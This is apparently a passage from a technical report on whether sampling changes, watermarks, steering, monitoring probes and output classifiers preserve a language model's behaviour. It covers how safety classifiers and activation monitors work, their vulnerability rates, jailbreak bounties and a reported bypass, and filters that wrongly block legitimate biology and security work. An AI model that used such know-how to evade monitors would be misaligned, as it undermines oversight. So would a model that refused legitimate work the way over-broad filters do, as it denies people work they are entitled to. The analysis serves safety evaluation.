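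The errors from a systematic perturbation all have the same sign, so they add up instead of cancelling. If the perturbation raises the score of every token in a 2,000-token harmful response by 0.01, the response's log-probability can rise by almost $0.01 \times 2000 = 20$. This would make the response nearly 500 million times more likely.

An intervention can make rare outputs much more likely without being aimed at anything harmful. With only two possible tokens, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 makes a one-in-a-million token a hundred times more likely, or one in 10,000, while the total variation distance for that choice is only 0.0001. The modified Gumbel-max sampler that Verma and colleagues built has a similar flaw and would make the rare token about 13 times more likely in the same two-token case.

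Steering is also systematic, since it typically adds the same vector at every token. Angell and colleagues steer models away from refusing so that harmful responses become common enough to study. A company that steers for some other trait doesn't intend this effect, but its vector may overlap with the one for refusal, and it has to measure side effects to find out.

Rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a rare harmful response, even when nobody intends it to. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without instructing it to make them more effective. One request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had an estimated 0.9-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful response from Phi-4, while its worst paraphrase had a 19% chance. This was an extreme case picked from many, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common.

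The worst case does overstate what many systematic interventions would do. Dorman and colleagues use *exponential tilting* as a sampling tool, and it also serves as a simple model of an intervention that favours some property $\phi$ of the response:

$$Q(y) = \frac{e^{\lambda \phi(y)}\,P(y)}{Z}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the tilt and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose $\phi$ follows a bell curve, the harmful responses are the one in a million with the highest $\phi$, and the tilt raises the average $\phi$ by half a standard deviation. The total variation distance is about 0.2, and the harmful responses become about ten times likelier. A different change with the same total variation distance could make them nearly 200,000 times likelier.

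A company can't work out from the distance alone which of these increases it will get. It has to understand how the intervention changes the tail of the distribution, or estimate the rare event's probability in both systems. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed for the second option by using *importance sampling*. They draw responses from a steered, unsafe version of the model, and weight each harmful one by its probability under the system of interest divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The weighted average estimates how often the system of interest would produce a harmful response. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples would usually contain no harmful responses. But the method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to check a commercial model.

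## The same output from the same random numbers

A *same-seed comparison* looks at individual outputs instead of probabilities. Once the software has drawn its random numbers $u$, only one response to a given prompt is possible, so the reference system amounts to a function $f(x,u)$ of the prompt and the numbers. The system with the intervention is another function, $g(x,u)$. The tester runs both on the same prompt with the same numbers and checks whether

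$$g(x,u) = f(x,u).$$

If this holds for every $u$, the two response distributions are equal, because the probability of a response is the share of random numbers that lead to it.

Two systems can give each word the same probability and still choose different words from the same random number. Suppose the reference system writes "grey" whenever $u$ is below 0.6, and an intervention replaces $u$ with $1-u$, which has the same distribution. The new system writes "grey" whenever $u$ is above 0.4, so the probability is still 0.6. But the two systems agree only when $u$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the same seed gives different words 80% of the time.

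A watermark that meets per-response equality has a similar effect. It replaces the ordinary random number with an unrelated one computed from the key. Two unrelated draws give the same weather 52% of the time, and they match on twenty such choices in a row about two times in a million. The watermark can therefore change nearly every response without changing any response's probability.

### Whether a different draw harms anyone

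Suppose a student asks a watermarked model a question that it answers correctly 60% of the time. The student gets a wrong answer, hands it in and fails. On learning about the watermark, the student might argue:

1. The watermark supplied the random number that led to the wrong answer.
2. Without the watermark, the software would have used a different number.
3. A different number would probably have led to the right answer, because the model is right 60% of the time.
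4. So the watermark probably cost the student the right answer.

Courts use a similar test in medical malpractice cases. To establish fault, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach in care (Oberst and Sontag, 2019, *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*).

The third step assumes that the run without the watermark would have used an independent random number. Other assumptions fit the two systems equally well:

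| How the two runs share randomness | Wrong with the watermark, right without it | Right with the watermark, wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same number in both | 0% | 0% |
| Independent numbers | 24% | 24% |
| $u$ in one, $1-u$ in the other | 40% | 40% |

These are only three of the possibilities. *TACC* (2026), a paper on causal models, notes that infinitely many joint distributions are compatible with the same two separate distributions. Comparing the systems' outputs can't settle which joint distribution is right, because nobody observes both outcomes of a single request. So "what the student would have got" is undefined until someone specifies how the two runs share randomness. The two columns are equal however they share it, because the watermark doesn't change the model's accuracy.

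The student could reply that the server's ordinary random number generator was in a definite state and would have produced a definite number. That may be true, and it could even be checked if the user had supplied a seed. But that number would depend on accidents, such as how many numbers the generator had already produced for other people. Using the watermark is like replacing one fair lottery draw with another. Some losers would have won the other draw, but the replacement lowered nobody's chances, so it is hard to see it as a harm.

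The complaint is stronger if the student tried again and got the same wrong answer because the key was fixed. That loss comes from the failure of joint equality and doesn't depend on assumptions about what would have happened in the first attempt.

It is also stronger if the intervention changes the probabilities. Suppose steering raises the chance of a wrong answer from $p$ to $q$. Among the people who get wrong answers from the steered model, the share who would have got right ones from the reference system is at least

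$$1 - \frac{p}{q},$$

however the runs share randomness, because only a share $p$ of all users can get wrong answers from the reference system. If errors rise from 1% to 3%, at least two thirds of the affected users can blame the steering, although nobody can say which two thirds. The bound passes one half, and so makes the claim more likely than not, when the intervention more than doubles the risk. Under per-response equality, the bound is zero.

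### Gumbel-max counterfactuals

Saying more about individual cases requires a convention for sharing randomness. The obvious one is to use the same $u$ in both runs, but Oberst and Sontag show that with more than two outcomes the result depends on something irrelevant. The software lays the words' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the word whose interval contains $u$. Their example, with weather words in place of numbered outcomes, has these probabilities:

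| Word | Reference system | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| damp | 0.25 | 0 |
| grey | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| windy | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Suppose the reference system wrote "grey". With the words in this order, $u$ was between 0.25 and 0.5. In the steered system that interval corresponds to "overcast", so the steered model would have written "overcast", even though steering made that word less likely and did not change the probability of "grey". If "windy" came before "overcast" in the list, the same $u$ would give "windy". The counterfactual output therefore depends on the order of the vocabulary, which has no effect on the probabilities.

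The order also affects how often the two runs agree. No way of sharing randomness can make them agree more often than $1 - \mathrm{TV}$. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) simulated a vocabulary of 32 tokens at a total variation distance of about 0.18, which allows up to 82% agreement. Sharing $u$ in a fixed order produced only 41% or 60% agreement, depending on how the simulation altered the probabilities.

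Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called *counterfactual stability*. An outcome may change from $i$ to $j$ only if the intervention multiplied the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. The Gumbel-max rule meets this condition if each word keeps its own random number in both runs. In the example, the probability of "grey" stayed the same, that of "overcast" fell, and that of "windy" rose by a factor of 2.5, so "grey" can change to "windy" but not to "overcast". Under the rule, a run that chose "grey" chooses it again 77% of the time and changes to "windy" 23% of the time. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a simpler case with two tokens. If the probability of the first rises from 0.6 to 0.7, every run that chose it will choose it again.

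Stability is a reasonable requirement, but it is a convention. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish the Gumbel-max mechanism from others that give the same probabilities. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) note in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that other mechanisms are also stable. They prefer Gumbel-max partly because it is the only mechanism that gives the right probabilities by adding independent noise from a single distribution to each token's score and picking the highest.

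*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) criticises token-level counterfactuals because they always raise the probability of the token that actually appeared. That makes sense until the original and counterfactual texts diverge. After that, the random numbers that made "grey" more likely as the fortieth token still make it more likely there, even if the sentence is now about something else.

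The convention affects ordinary evaluations too. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compared models that shared their random numbers. On benchmarks, this led to the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples, because much of the random variation cancelled out. But when a strong language model judged pairs of answers, the win rates differed from those under independent sampling. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) explains that a pairwise judgement can depend on how the two answers are coupled. If a judge prefers "grey", two copies of the weather model each win 24% of the time with independent draws, but always tie with shared ones. So even a large study of how often watermarked answers beat unwatermarked ones can't measure how many people the watermark harmed.

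### Side effects of steering and editing

Ravfogel and colleagues used Gumbel-max counterfactuals to look for unintended effects. Their method has three steps:

1. The original model continues the first five words of a random Wikipedia sentence for up to 25 tokens.
2. An algorithm works backwards from the continuation to a set of random numbers that could have produced it.
3. The altered model generates its own continuation using those numbers.

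If the two models had the same token probabilities, the texts would be identical, so any difference, apart from rounding errors, comes from a change in the probabilities. Independent samples differ even when they come from the same model, so they can't give such direct evidence.

They tested two kinds of steering, one intended to make answers more truthful and the other to shift representations of men's biographies towards those of women. They also tested instruction tuning and MEMIT, a method for changing a single fact. Both alter the model's weights, so they aren't inference-time interventions, but they are useful comparisons. Each test used 500 sentences, few of which should have had anything to do with the intervention.

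MEMIT was the most precise, but its edits still changed the unrelated text by 10–15% in normalised edit distance. This metric counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. With instruction tuning, text about an Egyptian weightlifter changed to describe a squash player.

They also looked at text that MEMIT was supposed to change. One edit was meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Of 75 sentences that had placed the museum in Paris, 54.6% now placed it in Rome, often with other changes. In one, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108.

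Edit distance detects changes better than it measures their importance, because one altered word can change all the text after it. If an intervention shifts each token's probabilities by a total variation distance of 0.01, as many as 39% of 25-token continuations could differ under shared Gumbel noise. Edit distance also can't show whether a change is for better or worse. Ravfogel and colleagues count the squash player example as a correction of an error in the original sentence, but in another example both versions were wrong.

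### Speculative decoding

*Speculative decoding* makes a large model faster by having a small draft model guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. Let $p(x)$ be the large model's probability for token $x$ and $q(x)$ the draft model's. The software keeps a guess with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right).$$

If speculative decoding rejects the small model's guess, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to $\max(0,\, p(x)-q(x))$, where $p$ is the large model's distribution and $q$ is the small model's. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) proves that the resulting token, whether accepted or replaced, has exactly the distribution $p$.

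Suppose the draft model guesses "grey" 80% of the time and "overcast" 20% of the time, while the large model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. The software keeps three quarters of the "grey" guesses, so "grey" appears 60% of the time. It replaces the rest with "overcast", which raises the share of "overcast" from 20% to 40%. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends the proof to whole responses by induction.

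Speculative decoding nevertheless fails a same-seed comparison. It uses random numbers to guess tokens and to decide whether to keep them, so the same seed generally produces a different text. The difference is harmless because each text is as likely as before, and using fresh random numbers for every response also preserves joint equality.

At temperature zero there are no random numbers, and the output should be the same with and without the draft model. vLLM has an automated test for this, and *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes how it failed intermittently on Nvidia's L4 chips. The large model processed four tokens at a time with speculative decoding and one at a time without it. The algorithm was correct, but processing a different number of tokens at once can change the rounding.

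### Rounding and server load

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example of how rounding makes the order of addition matter. In ordinary computer arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ equals 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ equals 0.1.

Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics chip gives the same result every time, down to the last digit. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests also gives the same answers. Thinking Machines, an AI company, therefore rejects the popular explanation that outputs vary because the chip's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order.

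The variation comes from the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. The chip runs small programs called *kernels*, which split long sums differently depending on the batch size. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole sum by itself, but in a small one, several cores may share a sum and combine their partial results, which changes the order of addition.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common full text appeared only 78 times, so at least 92% of the possible pairs of runs differed, and the reference system fails a same-seed comparison with itself.

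Such flips are rare at any one token. *MarginGate* (2026) found that batching changed the chosen token at 0.3–1.3% of steps across five open models. At these steps, the two leading tokens were nearly tied. But if flips occurred evenly through the text, even the lower rate would leave only about 5% of 1,000-token responses unchanged. Changing the number format has a larger effect. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) compared two common 16-bit formats on six small models and found that 49–100% of prompts gave different outputs. A description of the reference system should therefore include the number format as well as the weights.

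The remedy is to use *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, they increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, though Thinking Machines had not yet put much effort into optimising them.

vLLM's version is still in beta and may slow the server down, according to its documentation, *Batch Invariance*. Operators have to switch it on. It supports recent Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips and works both at temperature zero and when sampling from a fixed seed, but it does not yet cover every way of dividing a model among several chips. The L4 test failed with the feature switched on, so the setting alone doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

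Another approach is to check the output afterwards. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, rechecks them with a fixed order of addition, and goes back if the two results differ. MarginGate rechecks only near-ties. On Llama-3.1-8B, it produced deterministic text while rechecking 18.56% of steps.

A same-seed comparison can also allow for rounding instead of eliminating it. In *DiFR* (2025), a verifier checks whether a company is running a model as advertised. The verifier recomputes each token with the same Gumbel noise and measures how far the company's token fell short of its own choice. Rounding should cause only small shortfalls, while a badly configured system should cause larger ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough for the method to reliably detect every misconfiguration tested.

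### Flipped answers at equal accuracy

The simplest same-seed comparison is to run two systems on a benchmark at temperature zero and count *flips*, the answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If 68 out of 1,000 answers change in each direction, accuracy stays the same even though 13.6% of the answers have flipped.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced this measure for compressed models. It tested six kinds of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits. Accuracy changed by 0–2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Quantization usually alters the weights, so it falls outside the definition of an inference-time intervention, but the measure works just as well for steering or a new serving engine.

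Accuracy can stay level despite so many flips if wrong answers are much more likely to change than right ones. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a random change to a wrong answer makes it right only one time in three. At 70% accuracy, wrong answers would therefore have to be seven times as likely to change as right ones for the score to stay level. This is plausible if the model is usually less certain when it is wrong, because a small disturbance can then change its answer.

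A flip at temperature zero differs from a changed draw under a watermark because there are no random numbers to share. Apart from rounding, what the user would have got from the reference system is well defined. Suppose a company's agent decides refund cases at temperature zero, and an intervention flips 68 decisions each way. Then 68 identifiable customers lose refunds they would otherwise have received. Equal accuracy means only that the gains and losses balance across customers, whereas per-response equality preserves each customer's chances.

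*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) summarises a study by Almeida Felicio of 19 language models, in which the flip rate was close to the average total variation distance between the original and compressed models. It also describes a correction by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who count only the flips beyond those caused by changing the engine, restarting the server or changing the batch. Without this correction, the count would include flips caused by ordinary rounding rather than by the intervention.

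A low flip rate can also hide a systematic change, because a count of flips only detects shifts large enough to change an answer. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) compressed a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images. Only 265 of 9,000 answers flipped, but the underlying scores could still move towards those the model produced for an averaged image, which suggests that it was relying less on the actual picture.

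### Monitoring hooks

In exact arithmetic, a monitoring hook that only reads activations meets the strictest criterion, because it leaves $g(x,u) = f(x,u)$ for every prompt and every set of random numbers. It therefore also meets all the criteria based on probabilities, with a total variation distance of zero. Steering doesn't guarantee this, and neither does a watermark that replaces the random numbers.

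A read-only hook can still change the text. To save time, serving software often merges several operations into one kernel, so the intermediate activations never reach the chip's main memory. A hook that needs those activations may force the software to run the operations separately, with different rounding. A hook also takes up memory and time, which can change how the server groups requests into batches. Either effect could change the output from "Queens, New York" to "New York City".

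Batch-invariant kernels deal with the change in grouping, but they don't ensure that merged and separate kernels agree. Batch invariance is also delicate. According to the vLLM documentation, it requires running certain models without the usual compiler on some Nvidia chips.

These rounding errors are no worse than the ones a busy server already produces, and there is no reason to expect them to favour harmful answers. A company can reasonably claim that a hook adds nothing to ordinary variation if outputs with and without it differ no more often than two sets of outputs without it differ from each other. To claim that the outputs are identical, the company needs deterministic kernels and an exact match. One mismatch in a deterministic system refutes that claim, whereas detecting a small shift in probabilities can take many thousands of samples.

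Hooks of this kind already run in major products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The probes read middle-layer activations that Gemini computes anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself, which takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed for a language model to check the request.

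At Anthropic, monitoring activations has become more urgent because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. Anthropic is increasingly basing its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

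A hook stops being passive once its reading can affect the output. In the system that Kramár and colleagues describe, a score above a threshold can trigger a safeguard instead of further generation. They also tested a cascade with two thresholds, in which the probe's score settles the case if it is very low or very high, and a language model handles the uncertain cases, fewer than 10% of the total. If the cascade only writes to a log, a false alarm doesn't change the response, but if a safeguard depends on the cascade's result, a false alarm can deny someone an answer. That risk is considerable in this field because requests for attacks closely resemble ordinary defensive security work.

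Whether a hook counts as passive also depends on how much of the system's behaviour the claim covers. If a staff member reads the log a week later and suspends an account, the hook was passive for the original reply but not for the user's later requests. With an agent, even a delay can matter. If a hook holds a refund request for ten seconds while a second model examines it, the agent's words may stay the same, but another process may change the order before the agent queries the database.

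## Output filters: unchanged unless triggered

Once a classifier can stop a reply, the system no longer matches the reference system on every prompt, but it can still match it wherever the classifier doesn't fire. *Conditional preservation* is the requirement that it does. In the notation of the same-seed comparison, with $f$ for the reference system and $g$ for the filtered one, the requirement is

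$$g(x,u) = f(x,u) \quad \text{whenever } f(x,u) \text{ passes the filter.}$$

Anthropic made a claim of this kind in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, but it has stricter classifiers that hand some requests to Claude Opus 4.8. In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no handover, and for those sessions Anthropic described Fable 5's performance as "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5".

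The *block rate* $b$ is the probability that the reference system's response to a given prompt fails the filter. If a filter judges only the prompt, $b$ is either 0 or 1. Under conditional preservation, the two systems give the same response with probability at least $1-b$, so the total variation distance between them is at most $b$, whatever the company does with blocked responses. The design determines how much more likely a rare harmful response can become.

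### Refusing, regenerating and rerouting

The simplest design replaces a blocked response with a fixed refusal. Every response that passes keeps its old probability, and only the refusal becomes more likely. KL divergence is a poor measure for this design because it is infinite if the reference system never writes that exact refusal, even though the refusal is harmless.

*Regeneration* samples again until a response passes. A passing response $y$ can appear at the first attempt, or after one block, or after two, and so on, which gives

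$$Q(y) = P(y)\,(1 + b + b^2 + \dots) = \frac{P(y)}{1-b}.$$

Resampling until a response passes the filter produces the reference distribution conditional on acceptance. The blocked responses lose their combined probability of $b$, so the total variation distance is exactly $b$. The probability of every other response is multiplied by $1/(1-b)$, so the KL divergence from the reference is $-\ln(1-b)$, and no event becomes more likely by more than that factor. The derivation assumes fresh random numbers at each attempt, which may not hold with a fixed watermark key.

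*Rerouting* sends the request to a second model with its own response distribution $R$. A response that passes the filter then has probability $P(y) + b\,R(y)$. With a block rate of 0.5%, the three designs compare as follows:

| After a block | Total variation distance | KL divergence | Largest increase for a response that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.005 | infinite if the refusal is new | none |
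| Regeneration | 0.005 | 0.00501 | a factor of 1.00503 |
| Rerouting | at most 0.005 | depends on the second model | up to 0.005 in probability |

Suppose the reference system gives a particular harmful response one time in a million, and the filter misses it. The probability of that response stays the same with refusals, rises to 1.005 in a million with regeneration, and rises to 51 in a million with rerouting if the second model gives it 1% of the time. So a company that reroutes also has to test the second model on the requests that model will receive.

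Regeneration is risky on dangerous prompts, where the block rate can be far above average. Suppose the filter blocks 99% of the responses to such a prompt, another 0.1% are harmful but slip through, and the remaining 0.9% are harmless. If the software replaces blocked responses with refusals, users see a harmful response 0.1% of the time. If it resamples until a response passes, they see one 10% of the time. Limiting the number of attempts, then refusing, reduces this problem. With at most $n$ attempts and a block rate of $b$, regeneration multiplies the rate of harmful responses by $1 + b + \dots + b^{n-1}$, which never exceeds $n$.

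### Stopped replies, long conversations and agents

These formulas treat a response as a finished text that the filter either passes or blocks, but chat services usually show text as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a classifier at Anthropic that estimates after every token how likely the full response is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the software stops the reply, leaving the user with a fragment that is neither the reference response nor a clean refusal.

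The text shown before the filter stops a response can itself be harmful. In a test on 10,000 responses to attack prompts, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases a grading model judged that the text already shown was harmful. In an earlier trial, the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response, a fault that a test of the classifier alone would have missed.

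Checking every token also makes long replies more likely to trigger the filter. With a false alarm rate of one in a million per token, the filter would stop 0.02% of 200-token replies but 0.2% of 2,000-token replies. Cunningham and colleagues average a probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token is less likely to end a reply.

One block can change which model answers the rest of a conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the software reruns a blocked request on an Opus model, tells the user, and keeps the conversation on Opus. The user can switch back, but the original request stays in the conversation and may trigger another block. If each turn has a 0.5% chance of a block and the user never switches back, Opus will answer an average of nearly 10% of the turns in a 40-turn conversation.

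If a user turns off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation. Through the API, a block stops the request unless the developer has set up a fallback. So the same classifier on the same model can lead to a rerouted answer in one product and no answer in another.

Some effects don't appear in the text. Rerunning a request takes time, and checking tokens in batches can delay even the replies that pass. Anthropic also charges for requests that a biology classifier blocks before any output, including harmless questions that trigger it by mistake. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

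For an agent, a block also affects every later step, and the trigger may be something the user never typed, since Fable 5's classifiers also check files, search results and other material the model reads. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, where the safeguards intervened. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test where an Opus model took over such tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, compared with 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic says the interventions probably lowered Fable 5.1's scores, but it gives no margin of error for the two Terminal-Bench scores, so ordinary variation between runs may account for part of the gap.

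### Block rates on real traffic

Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained their classifiers on artificial conversations. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of each. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the response as it appears.

A version of the classifiers aimed at chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a test on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. With so few extra refusals, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The system refused more than 95% of a separate set of attack prompts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

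The low block rate was partly a design choice. Sharma, Tong and colleagues picked the thresholds that stopped the most attacks while raising the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They also limited false positives on single questions and on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The best-known evidence of the method's strength comes from a different system. In a bug-bounty programme, testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards on nearly every question. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A later version with broader coverage than the chemical-weapons one refused about 1.74%. The 3,000 hours and the 0.38% come from different filters, so citing them together does not show that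 any one filter is both that safe and that convenient.

For the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues used a *shadow deployment*, in which classifiers score live traffic without acting on the result. This measures the block rate on the reference system directly, but it can't show how users react to a block. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheap probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. Their comparison covers four designs:

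| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers for request and response | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

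The paper's headline comparison is between a refusal rate of 0.05% and the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But the older design refused only 0.073% in the new tests, so most of that improvement must come from differences in thresholds, training or traffic rather than from the new architecture. The final design refuses slightly more than the two before it. Its clearest advantage is that it uses about a fortieth of the single classifier's compute.

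The vulnerability rate for the final design is based on one discovery in about 198,000 attempts. That is compatible with a true rate as high as 28 per million, so the apparent gain in security over the older design is uncertain.

### Who the filter blocks

An average block rate can conceal very different rates for different people. If group $g$ sends a share $w_g$ of all requests and has block rate $b_g$, the average is

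$$\bar b = \sum_g w_g\, b_g.$$

Suppose a filter blocks 0.1% of requests on average, biologists send 0.2% of requests, and every blocked request is theirs. Then the filter blocks half of biologists' requests and no one else's. The total variation distance is 0.5 for biologists and zero for everyone else. A random sample of 5,000 requests would contain only about ten from biologists, too few to measure their block rate precisely.

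Measurements on the 2025 system show this kind of concentration. The chemical-weapons classifiers raised the refusal rate on random conversations by only 0.38 percentage points, but wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. They blocked 3.4% of real users' chemistry questions, in addition to the 3.6% the model itself refused. They wrongly flagged 26.05% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA, nearly 70 times the increase on random conversations. The benchmark results suggest that experts are affected most, although benchmark questions aren't a sample of chemists' work. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness.

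Classifiers that refuse the same share of conversations overall can still affect scientists differently. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two ordinary classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other two.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a weaker model, knowing that this would produce many false positives. In August it rewrote the classifier's constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related handovers fell by about 85%. The change mainly helps students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic says that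 Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

If researchers accounted for no more than 15% of the original handovers, the total could fall by 85% without any improvement for them.

Security researchers similarly complained that simple tasks such as analysing code set off Fable 5's filters, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French technology site Developpez. At the end of June, Anthropic introduced a stricter classifier in response to a reported bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that this classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic expected Claude Code users to see about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from a policy change rather than better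 classification, because Fable 5.1 may now look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them.

Fable 5 keeps very little of its advantage for people doing offensive security work. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the classifiers catch cybersecurity tasks so effectively that Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on them. On average, over 95% of sessions involve no handover, but that doesn't help users whose work triggers the classifiers.

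### Judging preservation for each group

A promise of unchanged behaviour is useful to a customer only if it holds for the work that customer does. A hospital or security firm that relies on a global average could buy a system that behaves normally for almost everyone except its own staff. The provider can avoid misleading customers by reporting a block rate for each kind of work, with separate figures for harmless and harmful requests. It should define the groups by occupation or task before measuring. Otherwise a critic could define a group as "people whose requests the filter blocks" and show that every filter fails.

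The filter's defenders can reply that it is meant to change behaviour on requests that might help someone build a weapon, and that harmless requests resembling those come mostly from biologists. A filter that made errors equally often on requests from poets and virologists would be a worse classifier. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Intent is hard to judge from such a request, and attackers can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

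The reply also explains why a sensible filter can be wrong about most of what it blocks. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, and calls these requests a safety margin. Suppose missing a harmful request is a million times as bad as sending a harmless one to a weaker model. Then it is worth blocking any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. This policy minimises the expected harm even though nearly every user in the margin is innocent.

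Anthropic adds that holding Fable 5 back until the classifiers were more precise would have delayed its release by weeks or months. A biologist whose requests go to Opus has lost little compared with having only Opus, but has lost the model's main advantage compared with having unfiltered Mythos 5. Both comparisons are legitimate, but only the comparison with unfiltered Mythos 5 tests whether the filter leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

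So the reply can justify the filter without justifying a claim that behaviour is unchanged for biologists. Anthropic makes that distinction in its own notices, where it tells professional researchers not to expect Fable 5's full abilities in biology. But at launch, Fable 5 also had invisible safeguards against some work on developing frontier AI models. After AI researchers protested, the company made these safeguards visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Conditional preservation is almost useless to people affected by an invisible trigger, because they can't tell whether an answer came from the unchanged part of the system.

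Anthropic now sets its filters partly by group. *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists and security teams to apply to separate verification programmes, which give approved users more of the model's capabilities in their own field. This lowers the block rate for people who can show a legitimate need without lowering it for everyone. It also creates a new division within each profession. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only a set of US organisations had access to it, so a virologist in Boston and a virologist in Berlin could get answers to the same question from different models.

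## Activation steering: keeping capabilities and other behaviour

Steering usually acts on every token of every response, whereas an output filter leaves most responses alone. Because steering is meant to change how the model behaves, a claim that a steered model is "unchanged" can only be about everything except the behaviour the company set out to change. Two criteria cover what should stay the same.

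*Capability retention* concerns tests of ability. Let $A_k$ be the reference system's score on test $k$ and $A'_k$ the steered system's score. The steered system retains its capabilities within a margin $\varepsilon$ if

$$A'_k \ge A_k - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every test } k \text{ on a stated list.}$$

*Specificity* concerns the behaviours that steering was not aimed at. If $B_j$ measures how strongly behaviour $j$ shows in the model's responses, steering behaviour $i$ is specific within a margin $\delta$ if

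$$|B'_j - B_j| \le \delta \quad \text{for every behaviour } j \ne i \text{ on a stated list.}$$

A steering vector can meet either criterion, preserving capabilities or being specific, without meeting the other. Suppose a vector meant to shorten answers also makes the model agree with users' mistaken opinions. The vector isn't specific, but the model's score on a multiple-choice exam can stay the same because the exam contains no opinions to agree with. A vector that only makes the model decline questions about toxicology is specific, but it lowers the model's score on a chemistry exam.

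### Building the vector

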